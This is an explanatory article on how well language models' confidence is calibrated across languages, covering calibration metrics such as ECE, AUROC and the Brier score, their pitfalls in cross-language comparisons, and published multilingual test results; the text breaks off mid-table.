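# Whether language model confidence stays calibrated across languages and cultures

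## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that answers questions by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Some of its answers are wrong, so readers need to know how far to trust each one. Confidence is a number or phrase that expresses how likely an answer is to be right. It is calibrated when it matches the results, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Most research on calibration has used English, as *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes, although people ask the same models questions in many other languages.

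One question about Nigeria shows why language might matter for calibration. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which age range of women Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey had interviewed. All eight gave the correct answer, 15 to 49, in English, compared with seven in Nigerian Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba. The researchers had told the models to reply with the answer alone, so a wrong age range in Yoruba looked as assured as the right one in English. They did not measure confidence, and one question proves little about eight models.

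### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches that share. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones. These are easy to confuse, and imagining a few models that each answer 100 questions helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 30% confidence in each answer and gets 30 right. Its calibration is perfect, although its accuracy is poor. It has no discrimination, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Now suppose a second model gets 60 right, with 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, because discarding every answer below 95% confidence would leave only correct ones. Its calibration is poor, however, and it is overconfident, since its average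 confidence is about 95% and its accuracy is 60%. A third model that gets 95 right with 60% confidence in every answer is accurate but underconfident, and it also has no discrimination.

Calibration without discrimination occurs in real tests. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) included a baseline that based its confidence only on a model's overall accuracy on training questions, not on the content of each new question. Its confidence differed from accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 14 points for the paper's own method in French. But the baseline distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

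A model's average confidence can be equally close to its accuracy in two languages, even if its confidence is much better at separating right answers from wrong ones in one of them. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the same four-option questions in 15 languages. Its average confidence was close to its accuracy in both English (58.8% and 61.2%) and Yoruba (29.4% and 27.4%), though its accuracy in Yoruba was barely better than guessing. In English, its confidence averaged 68.0% on right answers and 44.2% on wrong ones, a difference that could help a user decide which answers to check. In Yoruba, the averages were 31.5% and 28.7%, which are too close to help much.

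### Where confidence comes from

Language models have no single built-in gauge of confidence. Researchers obtain it in several ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

Answer probability comes from the probabilities a model assigns, at each step of generating text, to every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the option letters, rescale them to add up to 100%, and treat the highest as the confidence in the chosen option, as Zhou and colleagues did. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, instead scored how predictable each candidate answer was to the model and turned those scores into probabilities. Confidence in free-text answers is harder to measure because the probability of a phrase depends on its wording as well as on the fact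 it expresses. A model may assign a low probability to "National Population Commission" merely because "NPC" would be an equally good answer.

P(True) avoids the wording problem by asking the model about its answer after it has produced one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. A second prompt shows the model the question and its proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "True" is its confidence. Outside English, the question, the answer and the checking instruction can each be in a different language, as when an English prompt checks an answer to a Hindi question. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes this complication.

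The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number, known as its stated confidence. One prompt, printed in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model its answer and requests a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The model generates this score as text, and models tend to repeat certain numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used only eight different values across a test of sentiment classification, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Huang and colleagues write that researchers still have a poor understanding of whether such numbers reflect anything inside the model.

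Models also express certainty without numbers, through epistemic markers such as "I think" or "it is definitely". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups these phrases with stated numbers, since both appear in the text of the reply. Across languages, however, the two need separate treatment, because a phrase has no fixed percentage and the nearest Yoruba equivalent of "I think" may not signal the same amount of doubt. Researchers can sort markers into strong and weak ones and count how often a strong one accompanies a wrong answer, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) does.

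Finally, a researcher can ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. Each extra sample requires another run of the model. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also get a confidence of 100%.

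A chatbot user sees the words of the reply, including any epistemic markers. They can also ask for a percentage, or repeat the question in fresh conversations and compare the results. Answer probability and P(True) require the token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not display. Software developers can sometimes get them through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that do not return them, but in a post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported getting them from both models with reasoning mode switched off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which gives them access to its token probabilities and to the internal states that Kyriakou and colleagues used to predict whether an answer was right.

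This difference in access affects which models researchers test. Yeom and colleagues needed token probabilities, so they tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Such results describe token probabilities, which most users never see, and come from models that many users don't use.

### Why languages might differ

The amount of text available in each language is an obvious possible reason for differences in calibration. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the web, found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify at the end of June 2026, compared with 6.1% for Spanish and 6.0% for German. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much is written in it online. Afolabi and colleagues found that the Nigerian languages in their test have between a tenth and a thousandth as many Wikipedia articles as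 better-documented languages with similar numbers of speakers.

A low-resource language is one with little text in a model's training data. Developers often keep that data private, so researchers usually estimate a language's share from public web pages. Zhou and colleagues used figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training datasets draw on. Common Crawl runs a language detector on each page and counts the page under its main language. The detector recognises 160 languages, which excludes most spoken languages. Common Crawl accepts that its archive leans towards English, and in December 2024 it invited speakers of other languages to help correct the imbalance.

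These estimates can also mislead about how well a model handles a language. Nigerian Pidgin has about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, fewer than Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa, yet the models Afolabi and colleagues tested lost the least accuracy in it. The researchers attribute this to Pidgin's English origins, which they say let models largely read it as English. Performance in a language also depends on the task. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found every model more accurate in English than on average across African languages, but Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

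Later training may widen the gap. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses. According to Zhou and colleagues, the assistant training of Meta's Llama 3 was mainly in English. Such training can change confidence even in languages missing from the training data. Huang and colleagues found that tuning without any Yoruba data raised models' confidence on Yoruba questions but did not change their accuracy.

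People also write about different things in different languages. A fact may appear on thousands of English pages and no Yoruba ones, or a local custom may appear only in Yoruba. A model trained on a fact in one language does not always produce it in another, as happened with the question about the Nigerian survey.

### Asking in a language and asking about a culture

Afolabi and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, to separate the language of a question from the country it is about, since a question in Yoruba need not be about Nigeria. They took 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates and census methods, and asked them about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in five languages. They then averaged accuracy over eight models.

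| | About the US or UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | about 50% | 20% |
| Asked in Yoruba | about 27% | 11% |

The country made the larger difference. Even in English, the models were far less accurate on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Yoruba was the worst language for asking about Nigeria, even though the two often appear together in writing.

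Afolabi and colleagues also left the questions in Yoruba and let the models reply in English. Accuracy on the Nigeria questions rose by only 1.9 points, and the researchers conclude that the models lack the facts. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the models still had to read Yoruba, and all eight could give at least one of the facts, the age range in the survey, in English. Whether language or missing knowledge is the bigger obstacle also depends on the kind of fact. The researchers note that language was the bigger obstacle in Afri-MCQA, an earlier benchmark of everyday African culture.

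The distinction matters for calibration because accuracy can fall for either reason, and confidence may fall with it in one case but stay high in the other. Different tests detect different cases. A parallel benchmark, such as the reading test Belebele, which covers 122 language varieties, has the same questions in every language, usually translated from English. Differences in scores therefore cannot come from one language having harder questions, unless the translation has distorted them. However, the subject matter is whatever the original question writers chose. Natively sourced questions start from local material in their own language. They are closer to what local people might ask, but two sets of them may differ in difficulty, which makes scores hard to compare. *NaijaFacts* combines the two approaches, with questions that native speakers wrote in Nigerian languages and then translated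 into English.

A model's confidence can be less well calibrated in some languages than in others without becoming more overconfident as the amount of training text shrinks. In Yoruba, for example, confidence could fall further than accuracy does, which would make the model underconfident. Studies have found errors in both directions. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), which covers 25 models, found that confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy outside English, a shift towards overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model that the company Cohere built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

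## How is calibration measured, and what can each measure hide?

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 80% was the correct confidence. Measuring calibration takes many answers with similar confidence. How researchers group those answers and which score they calculate can change which of two languages looks worse calibrated. The examples here use three invented languages, A, B and C, with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

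### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence. To draw one, a researcher groups the model's answers by confidence, often into ten groups that each span 10 percentage points. Each group becomes a point whose horizontal position is the group's average confidence and whose height is the share of its answers that are right.

If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The slope shows discrimination, since a flat line means low-confidence answers are right as often as high-confidence ones. Many diagrams also include a bar chart of how many answers fall in each group, because a point far from the diagonal is weak evidence of miscalibration if its group has only a few answers.

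In language A, a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60%. It gets 85% of the first group right and 55% of the second. Both points lie slightly below the diagonal, and the line between them rises steeply. In language B, the model splits its answers the same way but gets only 35% of the first group right and 25% of the second. The points are far below the diagonal, and the line is nearly flat.

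In language C, the model gives every answer 27% confidence and gets 25% right, as it might when guessing on four-option questions. Its diagram is a single point just below the diagonal. The Yoruba answers that Zhou and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1 8B were fairly close to this pattern.

A user would surely prefer the model's answers in A to those in C, where the confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes, but two of the most common scores rank C above A.

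### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ w|c − a|

Here w is a group's share of all answers, c is its average confidence and a is its accuracy. In A, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in both groups, so ECE is 0.05. In B, the gaps are 0.55 and 0.35, which average 0.45. In C, the only gap is 0.02.

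AUROC measures discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. If the model gave 200 answers in A, 140 would be right and 60 wrong, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,825 of them and the same confidence in 3,750, so AUROC is (3,825 + 1,875) / 8,400, or 0.68. In B it is 0.56. In C every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

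AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing every confidence by ten would ruin the calibration in A but leave AUROC at 0.68. AUROC is also unstable when either right or wrong answers are rare. Zhou and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.65 for a Mistral model in Bengali, where the model got only one of 1,000 questions right.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

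| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.420 | 0.188 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

C has the best ECE and, narrowly, the best Brier score. Its ECE is low because its confidence is constant and close to its overall accuracy, as with the baseline described earlier. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero this way.

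In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced all of a photograph classifier's confidences with a single number, its accuracy on a separate set of images. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, even though a constant confidence can't show which predictions are more likely to be correct. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that sharpens or softens all of a model's probabilities by one shared setting, only reduced ECE to 2.6%.

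Language models can unintentionally end up in a similar position. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two ways to train a model's confidence. Both reached similarly low ECE in most cases, but one had a worse AUROC when training labels were scarce, which suggests it had mainly learned to keep confidence near the model's average accuracy. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found that after temperature scaling, a question-answering model gave every prediction a confidence between 0.1 and 0.5. ECE improved, but users still couldn't easily tell which answers to discard.

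The trick in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment was visible in the Brier score, which rose from 0.227 to 0.275 while the photograph model's accuracy stayed the same. The Brier score doesn't reveal the calibration problem in language C because accuracy differs between languages A and C.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition of the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The decomposition follows from a few lines of algebra.

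Take a group in which every answer has confidence c and a share a of the answers is right. Each right answer costs (1 − c)² and each wrong one costs c². The average cost is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (c − a)² is the squared distance from the diagonal, and it disappears if confidence matches accuracy. The term a(1 − a) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which remains however well the model chooses c. Averaged over all groups, the variance within groups equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. The total variance is ā(1 − ā), where ā is overall accuracy. That gives Murphy's formula:

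Brier = REL − RES + UNC

REL = Σ w(c − a)²

RES = Σ w(a − ā)²

UNC = ā(1 − ā)

REL is the reliability term. Despite the name, a high value means poor calibration. RES is resolution, which grows as the groups' accuracies spread out. UNC is uncertainty, which depends only on the share of answers that are right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0.0025 | 0.2125 | 0.0004 |
| Resolution term | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0 |
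| Uncertainty term | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.1900 | 0.4200 | 0.1879 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives each term a practical meaning. Reliability is how much the score improves if we replace every confidence with the actual accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences score than a forecast that always gives the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast.

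The two faults need different remedies. A later statistical correction can in principle remove the reliability term, but Zhu and Ebert point out that it cannot improve resolution. Correcting the model in B would halve its Brier score to 0.2075, which is still barely better than the score of a model that answered "30%" every time.

A poor score can also hide useful information. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, applied a version of the split to rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. A leading European forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from a constant forecast of the average frequency of rain. But 0.066 of the system's score came from miscalibration, and without that it would have scored 0.200, better than the constant forecast. Likewise, a language model's confidence may score badly in one language but become useful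 after correction.

Murphy's formula is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. When a group covers a range, such as 80% to 90%, the three terms add up to the Brier score of the group averages, and Siegert shows that this leaves a remainder. A study that reports the terms should therefore also report the remainder, or calculate the terms as differences between scores, so that they always add up to the full Brier score.

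### Why raw Brier scores mislead between languages

The uncertainty term in the Brier score is highest, at 0.25, when a model gets half its answers right. It is 0.21 at 70% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.1875 at 25%. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% in English to 50% in another language, this term alone adds 0.16 to its Brier score, even if the calibration and discrimination terms don't change. If accuracy falls further, to 25%, the uncertainty term shrinks, so the lower accuracy can improve the score.

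C beats A because of a tiny difference in their reliability terms. C's uncertainty term is 0.0225 lower because 25% is further from one half than 70% is, but A gains the same amount from its resolution.

Differences of this kind can easily affect the Brier score more than miscalibration does. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a medical example. If the true chance of an event is 10% and a model predicts 20%, the expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it had predicted 10%. If the true chance rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts it exactly both times, the expected score worsens by 0.07. Hoessly recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context. Two languages in which a model has different accuracy do not meet that condition, even if the questions are the same.

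One remedy is the Brier skill score, which compares the Brier score with that of a naive system, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes. If the naive system always gives the overall accuracy as its confidence, the skill score is 1 − Brier/UNC. It is 0.10 for A, −1 for B and just below zero for C, so A now ranks first and C does slightly worse than the naive system. The skill score still mixes calibration with discrimination, so it cannot replace the separate terms.

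### Which way the error points

ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show their direction. An ECE of 0.20 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, a mixture of both. Someone using the model's confidence to decide whether to trust an answer in Hausa would tend to accept wrong answers if the model is overconfident and reject correct ones if it is underconfident.

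The simplest addition is the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In B it is 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.45. This equals the ECE, so every group is either overconfident or exactly calibrated. But a gap of zero does not prove that a model is well calibrated. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it is 90% confident and 50% of the time when it is 30% confident, with half its answers at each level. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, yet its ECE is 0.20.

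The two figures together give the whole picture. ECE is the overconfident part plus the underconfident part, while the signed gap is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. Therefore:

overconfident part = (ECE + gap) / 2

underconfident part = (ECE − gap) / 2

In the last example, each part is 0.10. The arithmetic works on any published table that gives ECE, accuracy and average confidence for the same answers. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that calibration error also splits exactly into these two kinds when there are no groups, and estimate each part separately.

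### How small tests inflate ECE

ECE is almost never zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model's confidence is always very close to 50% and it is right half the time. If a researcher splits its answers to 100 questions into ten groups of ten, each group has only about a one-in-four chance of containing exactly five right answers, the same as the chance of exactly five heads in ten coin tosses. On average, a group's accuracy is about 12 percentage points away from 50%. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of their direction, so they don't cancel, and the model's expected ECE is about 0.12.

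With 90 answers in each group, the expected ECE falls to about 0.04. If a study has 900 questions in English and 100 in Yoruba, a perfectly calibrated model of this kind would have an expected ECE three times as high in Yoruba as in English.

Giving each language the same number of questions reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a group of n answers with true accuracy a, measured accuracy differs from a by about √(2a(1 − a)/(πn)) on average, by chance. This gap is largest when a is one half. With 90 answers per group, it is 0.04 at 50% accuracy and 0.025 at 90%. A language in which the model is less accurate can therefore look worse calibrated by chance alone.

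Real multilingual tests are small enough for this to matter. Zhou and colleagues used ten groups, with 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU, a translated set of exam-style questions, and 400 per language from Belebele. With samples of that size, chance could raise a perfectly calibrated model's ECE by up to about 0.04 on MMMLU and 0.06 on Belebele. This effect could account for a gap of 0.02 between languages, but not one of 0.20.

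Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. They used a squared version of ECE, so their figures do not apply exactly to the standard version. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

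Murphy's terms have the same weakness. In the example with ten groups of ten, the model has no discrimination, but random variation between groups still produces an average resolution of 0.0225, which happens to equal the real resolution in language A. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, an article on weather forecasting, warns that terms calculated from a sample make the score after recalibration look better than it will be.

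### How to group the answers

Using fewer groups reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose one group covers confidences from 80% to 100%. Half its answers have 82% confidence and are all correct, and the other half have 98% confidence but only 80% are correct. The group's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so it adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence is off by 18 points in each half. ECE can therefore be too low as well as too high. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the number of answers.

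Researchers also have to choose the boundaries between groups. Equal-width groups, the usual choice, each cover the same range of confidence, such as 10 percentage points. When a model is nearly always very confident, most answers fall into the top group and the others are almost empty. Equal-size groups each hold the same number of answers, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave less biased estimates in all their comparisons on realistic data.

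Stated confidence causes problems for both. In the sentiment test described earlier, Qwen3-32B gave more than half its answers exactly 95% confidence, so dividing its answers into ten equal groups would put answers with identical confidence in different groups. In such cases it is better to make one group for each confidence value the model uses, which also makes Murphy's formula exact.

Small changes in how forecasts are grouped can alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same 92 rain forecasts with nine, ten and eleven equal-width groups and got three very different diagrams. They found that groups with equal numbers of forecasts could also be unstable, typically because of repeated values at the boundaries.

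Their alternative derives the groups from the data. It assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The method sorts the answers by confidence and starts with each as its own group, with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Whenever a group is more accurate than the next, more confident group, the method merges the two and averages over their answers, until accuracy no longer falls anywhere. If five answers in order of confidence are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the second and third merge, and the accuracies become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The researcher doesn't choose the number of groups, so two people with the same data will draw the same diagram.

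The assumption that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises is reasonable for weather forecasts, but it needs checking in languages that a model handles badly. If the model is right more often when its confidence is low, the method merges the groups that break the assumption and draws a flat line. The diagram then suggests that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, when higher confidence actually goes with lower accuracy. An AUROC below 0.5 would reveal this.

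Dimitriadis and colleagues also add bands that show how much of a deviation could be due to chance. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the measured line would usually fall if the model were perfectly calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the measured line and shows where the true line probably lies. Both bands assume that the answers are independent, or at least interchangeable, but answers to several questions about the same reading passage may not be.

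Newer estimators of calibration error avoid fixed groups too, but they have not made ECE obsolete. Berta and colleagues tested 17 of them on data with known calibration error. Some methods fit their correction to the same answers they score, as ordinary ECE does. Most of these overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE methods. But plain ECE with equal-size groups was about as accurate as the default V-ECE on the kind of error that ECE measures, and the methods that fit and score on the same answers were better at ranking eight models. These tests used classifiers for tabular data rather than language models.

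### Intervals for comparisons between languages

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on the particular questions in the test. The researcher draws a new test of the same size at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

When bootstrapping a parallel benchmark, each resample should keep all the language versions of a question together. A hard question is often hard in every language, so treating the versions as unrelated would misjudge the uncertainty in the difference between two languages. Yeom and colleagues resampled by question. The bootstrap does not remove the small-sample bias, though. The data already contain chance deviations and resampling adds new ones, so the whole interval may be too high.

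A study with many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examined 80 changes in ECE from storing models' parameters with less precision. Eleven had 95% bootstrap intervals that excluded zero, but about four would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed. The paper therefore also tested which changes were small enough to ignore, and could conclude that 48 of the 80 were smaller than 0.02. Comparing 122 language varieties with English at the same 95% level would produce about six false differences on average, even if calibration were equal in all of them.

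### Two checks on published tables

Readers rarely have the individual answers behind a table, but some combinations of scores are impossible.

**Squared ECE cannot exceed the Brier score, however the researcher groups the answers.** ECE averages the signed differences between confidence and outcome within each group before dropping the sign. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so ECE is at most the average distance between confidence and outcome. The square of that average is at most the average squared distance, which is the Brier score. An ECE of 0.40, for example, requires a Brier score of at least 0.16. Language B satisfies this limit, with a squared ECE of 0.2025 and a Brier score of 0.42.

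The check also works on averages across languages, provided both scores use the same answers and confidences. Some studies sum the squared errors over all answer options, which can only make the Brier score larger, so the limit still holds. If a study divides that sum by the number of options, the reader has to multiply the score by that number before applying the check. A row that still fails contains a mistake or an unstated difference in method, and some rows in Zhou and colleagues' tables fail.

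**Underconfident groups can add at most the model's overall accuracy to its ECE.** An underconfident group's miss is a − c, which is at most a because confidence cannot be negative. Summing w × a over these groups gives at most ā, the accuracy over all groups. Suppose a table lists an accuracy of 20% and an ECE of 0.35. Underconfident groups can contribute at most 0.20, so overconfident groups must contribute at least 0.15, and it would be wrong to describe the model as simply underconfident.

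The limit is tighter for four-option questions if the option probabilities add up to 100%. The chosen option then has at least 25%, so underconfidence can contribute at most three quarters of the accuracy, or 0.15 in this example. Overconfidence can contribute at most the share of answers that are wrong. Neither check proves that a table is correct, because many incorrect numbers also fall within these limits.

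### What to report for each language

Chidambaram and Ge urge researchers to publish a score such as the Brier score next to ECE, because ECE and accuracy alone cannot reveal whether a model gives every answer the same confidence. Comparisons between languages should also include the number of questions, along with the accuracy and average confidence, which give the signed gap. ECE should come with the number and type of groups, and with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. Researchers can estimate this chance ECE by keeping the model's confidences, randomly marking each answer right or wrong with a probability of being right equal to its confidence, and recalculating ECE over many such draws.

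Every row should include AUROC beside ECE, so that readers don't mistake a language like C for a success. The Brier score should appear with its three terms, because its total depends heavily on accuracy. A reliability diagram with bands shows where on the confidence scale the errors occur, and bootstrap intervals for the difference from English show which gaps are larger than expected by chance. Yeom and colleagues add that researchers should state the language of the question, the answer and the instruction to report confidence. If they also release the confidence and correctness of every answer, anyone can recalculate these figures with different groups.

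## Are answer probabilities less well calibrated outside English?

In published tests, answer probabilities are usually less well calibrated outside English, but the difference varies widely between models, and part of it comes from results that cannot be right. Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 test of text classifiers and a larger, more recent test of chatbots on multiple-choice questions.

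### Early evidence from classifiers

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) tested mBERT and XLM-R, models from Google and Facebook that cover about 100 languages, in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. A developer trains such a model on labelled examples of a task, such as guessing the star rating of a product review, and the model then gives a probability for each possible label rather than writing a reply. The researchers trained both models only on English examples, then tested them on the same tasks in other languages.

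| Task | Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | XLM-R | 7.3% | 13.3% | 19.1% (Swahili) |
| | mBERT | 5.4% | 12.3% | 45.2% (Thai) |
| Which event is the cause or effect? | XLM-R | 14.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% (Swahili) |
| | mBERT | 23.4% | 23.5% | 29.0% (Swahili) |
| How many stars did the reviewer give? | XLM-R | 7.2% | 9.7% | 13.5% (Chinese) |
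| | mBERT | 9.4% | 11.1% | 17.3% (Japanese) |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | XLM-R | 1.9% | 4.3% | 5.9% (Japanese) |
| | mBERT | 3.6% | 10.3% | 15.7% (Korean) |

Average ECE was higher outside English in all eight comparisons, though only slightly for mBERT on the cause-and-effect task. On that task, mBERT was badly calibrated in English too, and its accuracy in the other languages averaged 54.5% on questions with two options.

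The calibration errors were probably mostly overconfidence. Retraining XLM-R with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities, reduced its average ECE on the first task from 13.3% to 6.9%.

Ahuja and colleagues also checked whether ECE was higher in languages with less training text. For XLM-R, the correlation between ECE and the logarithm of the amount of training text was −0.80 and −0.85 on the first two tasks, which had the most varied languages, and −0.41 and −0.48 on the other two. But grammatical similarity to English predicted ECE about as well, with correlations from −0.46 to −0.93. The worst-calibrated languages in the last two tasks were Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which are very different from English but have plenty of training text.

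Each task covered only six to 15 languages, so one language can change the result. On the first task, the correlation between mBERT's expected calibration error (ECE) and the amount of training text was −0.40 with Thai included and −0.86 without it. The study also provides little evidence about the least-documented languages, because Swahili had the least data of any language tested.

### Eight chatbots on the same questions

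Zhou and colleagues extended the question to models that write replies, testing Llama 3.1, Aya, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Phi-4, Olmo 3, and a small DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. All were assistants rather than base models, and Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made calibration worse in every language they tested.

The questions came from two human-translated sets, MMMLU in 15 languages and Belebele in 122 language varieties. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the language of the question. Confidence was the highest of the rescaled probabilities for the four option letters.

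On MMMLU, Llama 3.1 had the largest gap between English and other languages, with an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other 14 languages. ECE was 15.8% in English and 21.2% elsewhere for Qwen2.5, and 12.1% and 13.7% for Qwen3. Olmo 3 had a slightly lower ECE outside English (27.2%, compared with 28.7% in English), but it was badly calibrated in every language.

Training on more languages may help, judging by the two Qwen models. Alibaba increased the number of supported languages from 29 in Qwen2.5 to 119 in Qwen3, and the difference in ECE between English and the other languages fell from more than five points to less than two. However, Alibaba changed much else between the two versions, and ECE also fell by almost four points in English, which wider language coverage would not obviously explain.

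The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Qwen2.5 got only 2.0% of the Yoruba questions right, and its difference from English was 3.5 points when Yoruba was excluded. The intervals around Qwen3's English and non-English figures overlap, so its remaining difference could be due to chance.

### Results that cannot be right

An accuracy of 2.0% is suspicious on four-option questions, because guessing would give about 25%. Mistral did even worse in Bengali, with one right answer out of 1,000. Scores this low suggest that the scoring failed. Perhaps the model's most likely next token was not one of the four option letters, so the researchers counted the answer as wrong.

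Mistral's ECE and Brier score for Bengali also cannot both be correct. Squared ECE cannot exceed the Brier score, but the ECE was 49.7%, or 0.247 when squared as a proportion, and the Brier score was 0.117.

This check depends on which version of the Brier score the researchers used. Zhou and colleagues don't print their formula, but Llama 3.1's Armenian results on Belebele indicate the version. Accuracy was 0.2%, ECE was 63.8% and the Brier score was 0.421. Because nearly every answer was wrong, average confidence must have been about 64%, so the right-or-wrong version must be at least 0.638², or about 0.41. The version that sums over all four options would be at least twice as high, because it also penalises the low probability on the correct option. The published score closely fits the right-or-wrong version.

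The check reveals ten impossible combinations in the 90 rows of the MMMLU tables for six of the models. Five are for Mistral, four for DeepSeek and one for Phi-4. All ten are in languages other than English and have an accuracy below 14%.

Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting results at or below chance, but they include such results in their averages. The next table shows how ECE changes without the languages in which a model's accuracy was below 25%.

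| Model | English | Average of the other 14 languages | Average without accuracy below 25% | Languages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.6% | 23.5% | 22.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 19.3% | 4 |
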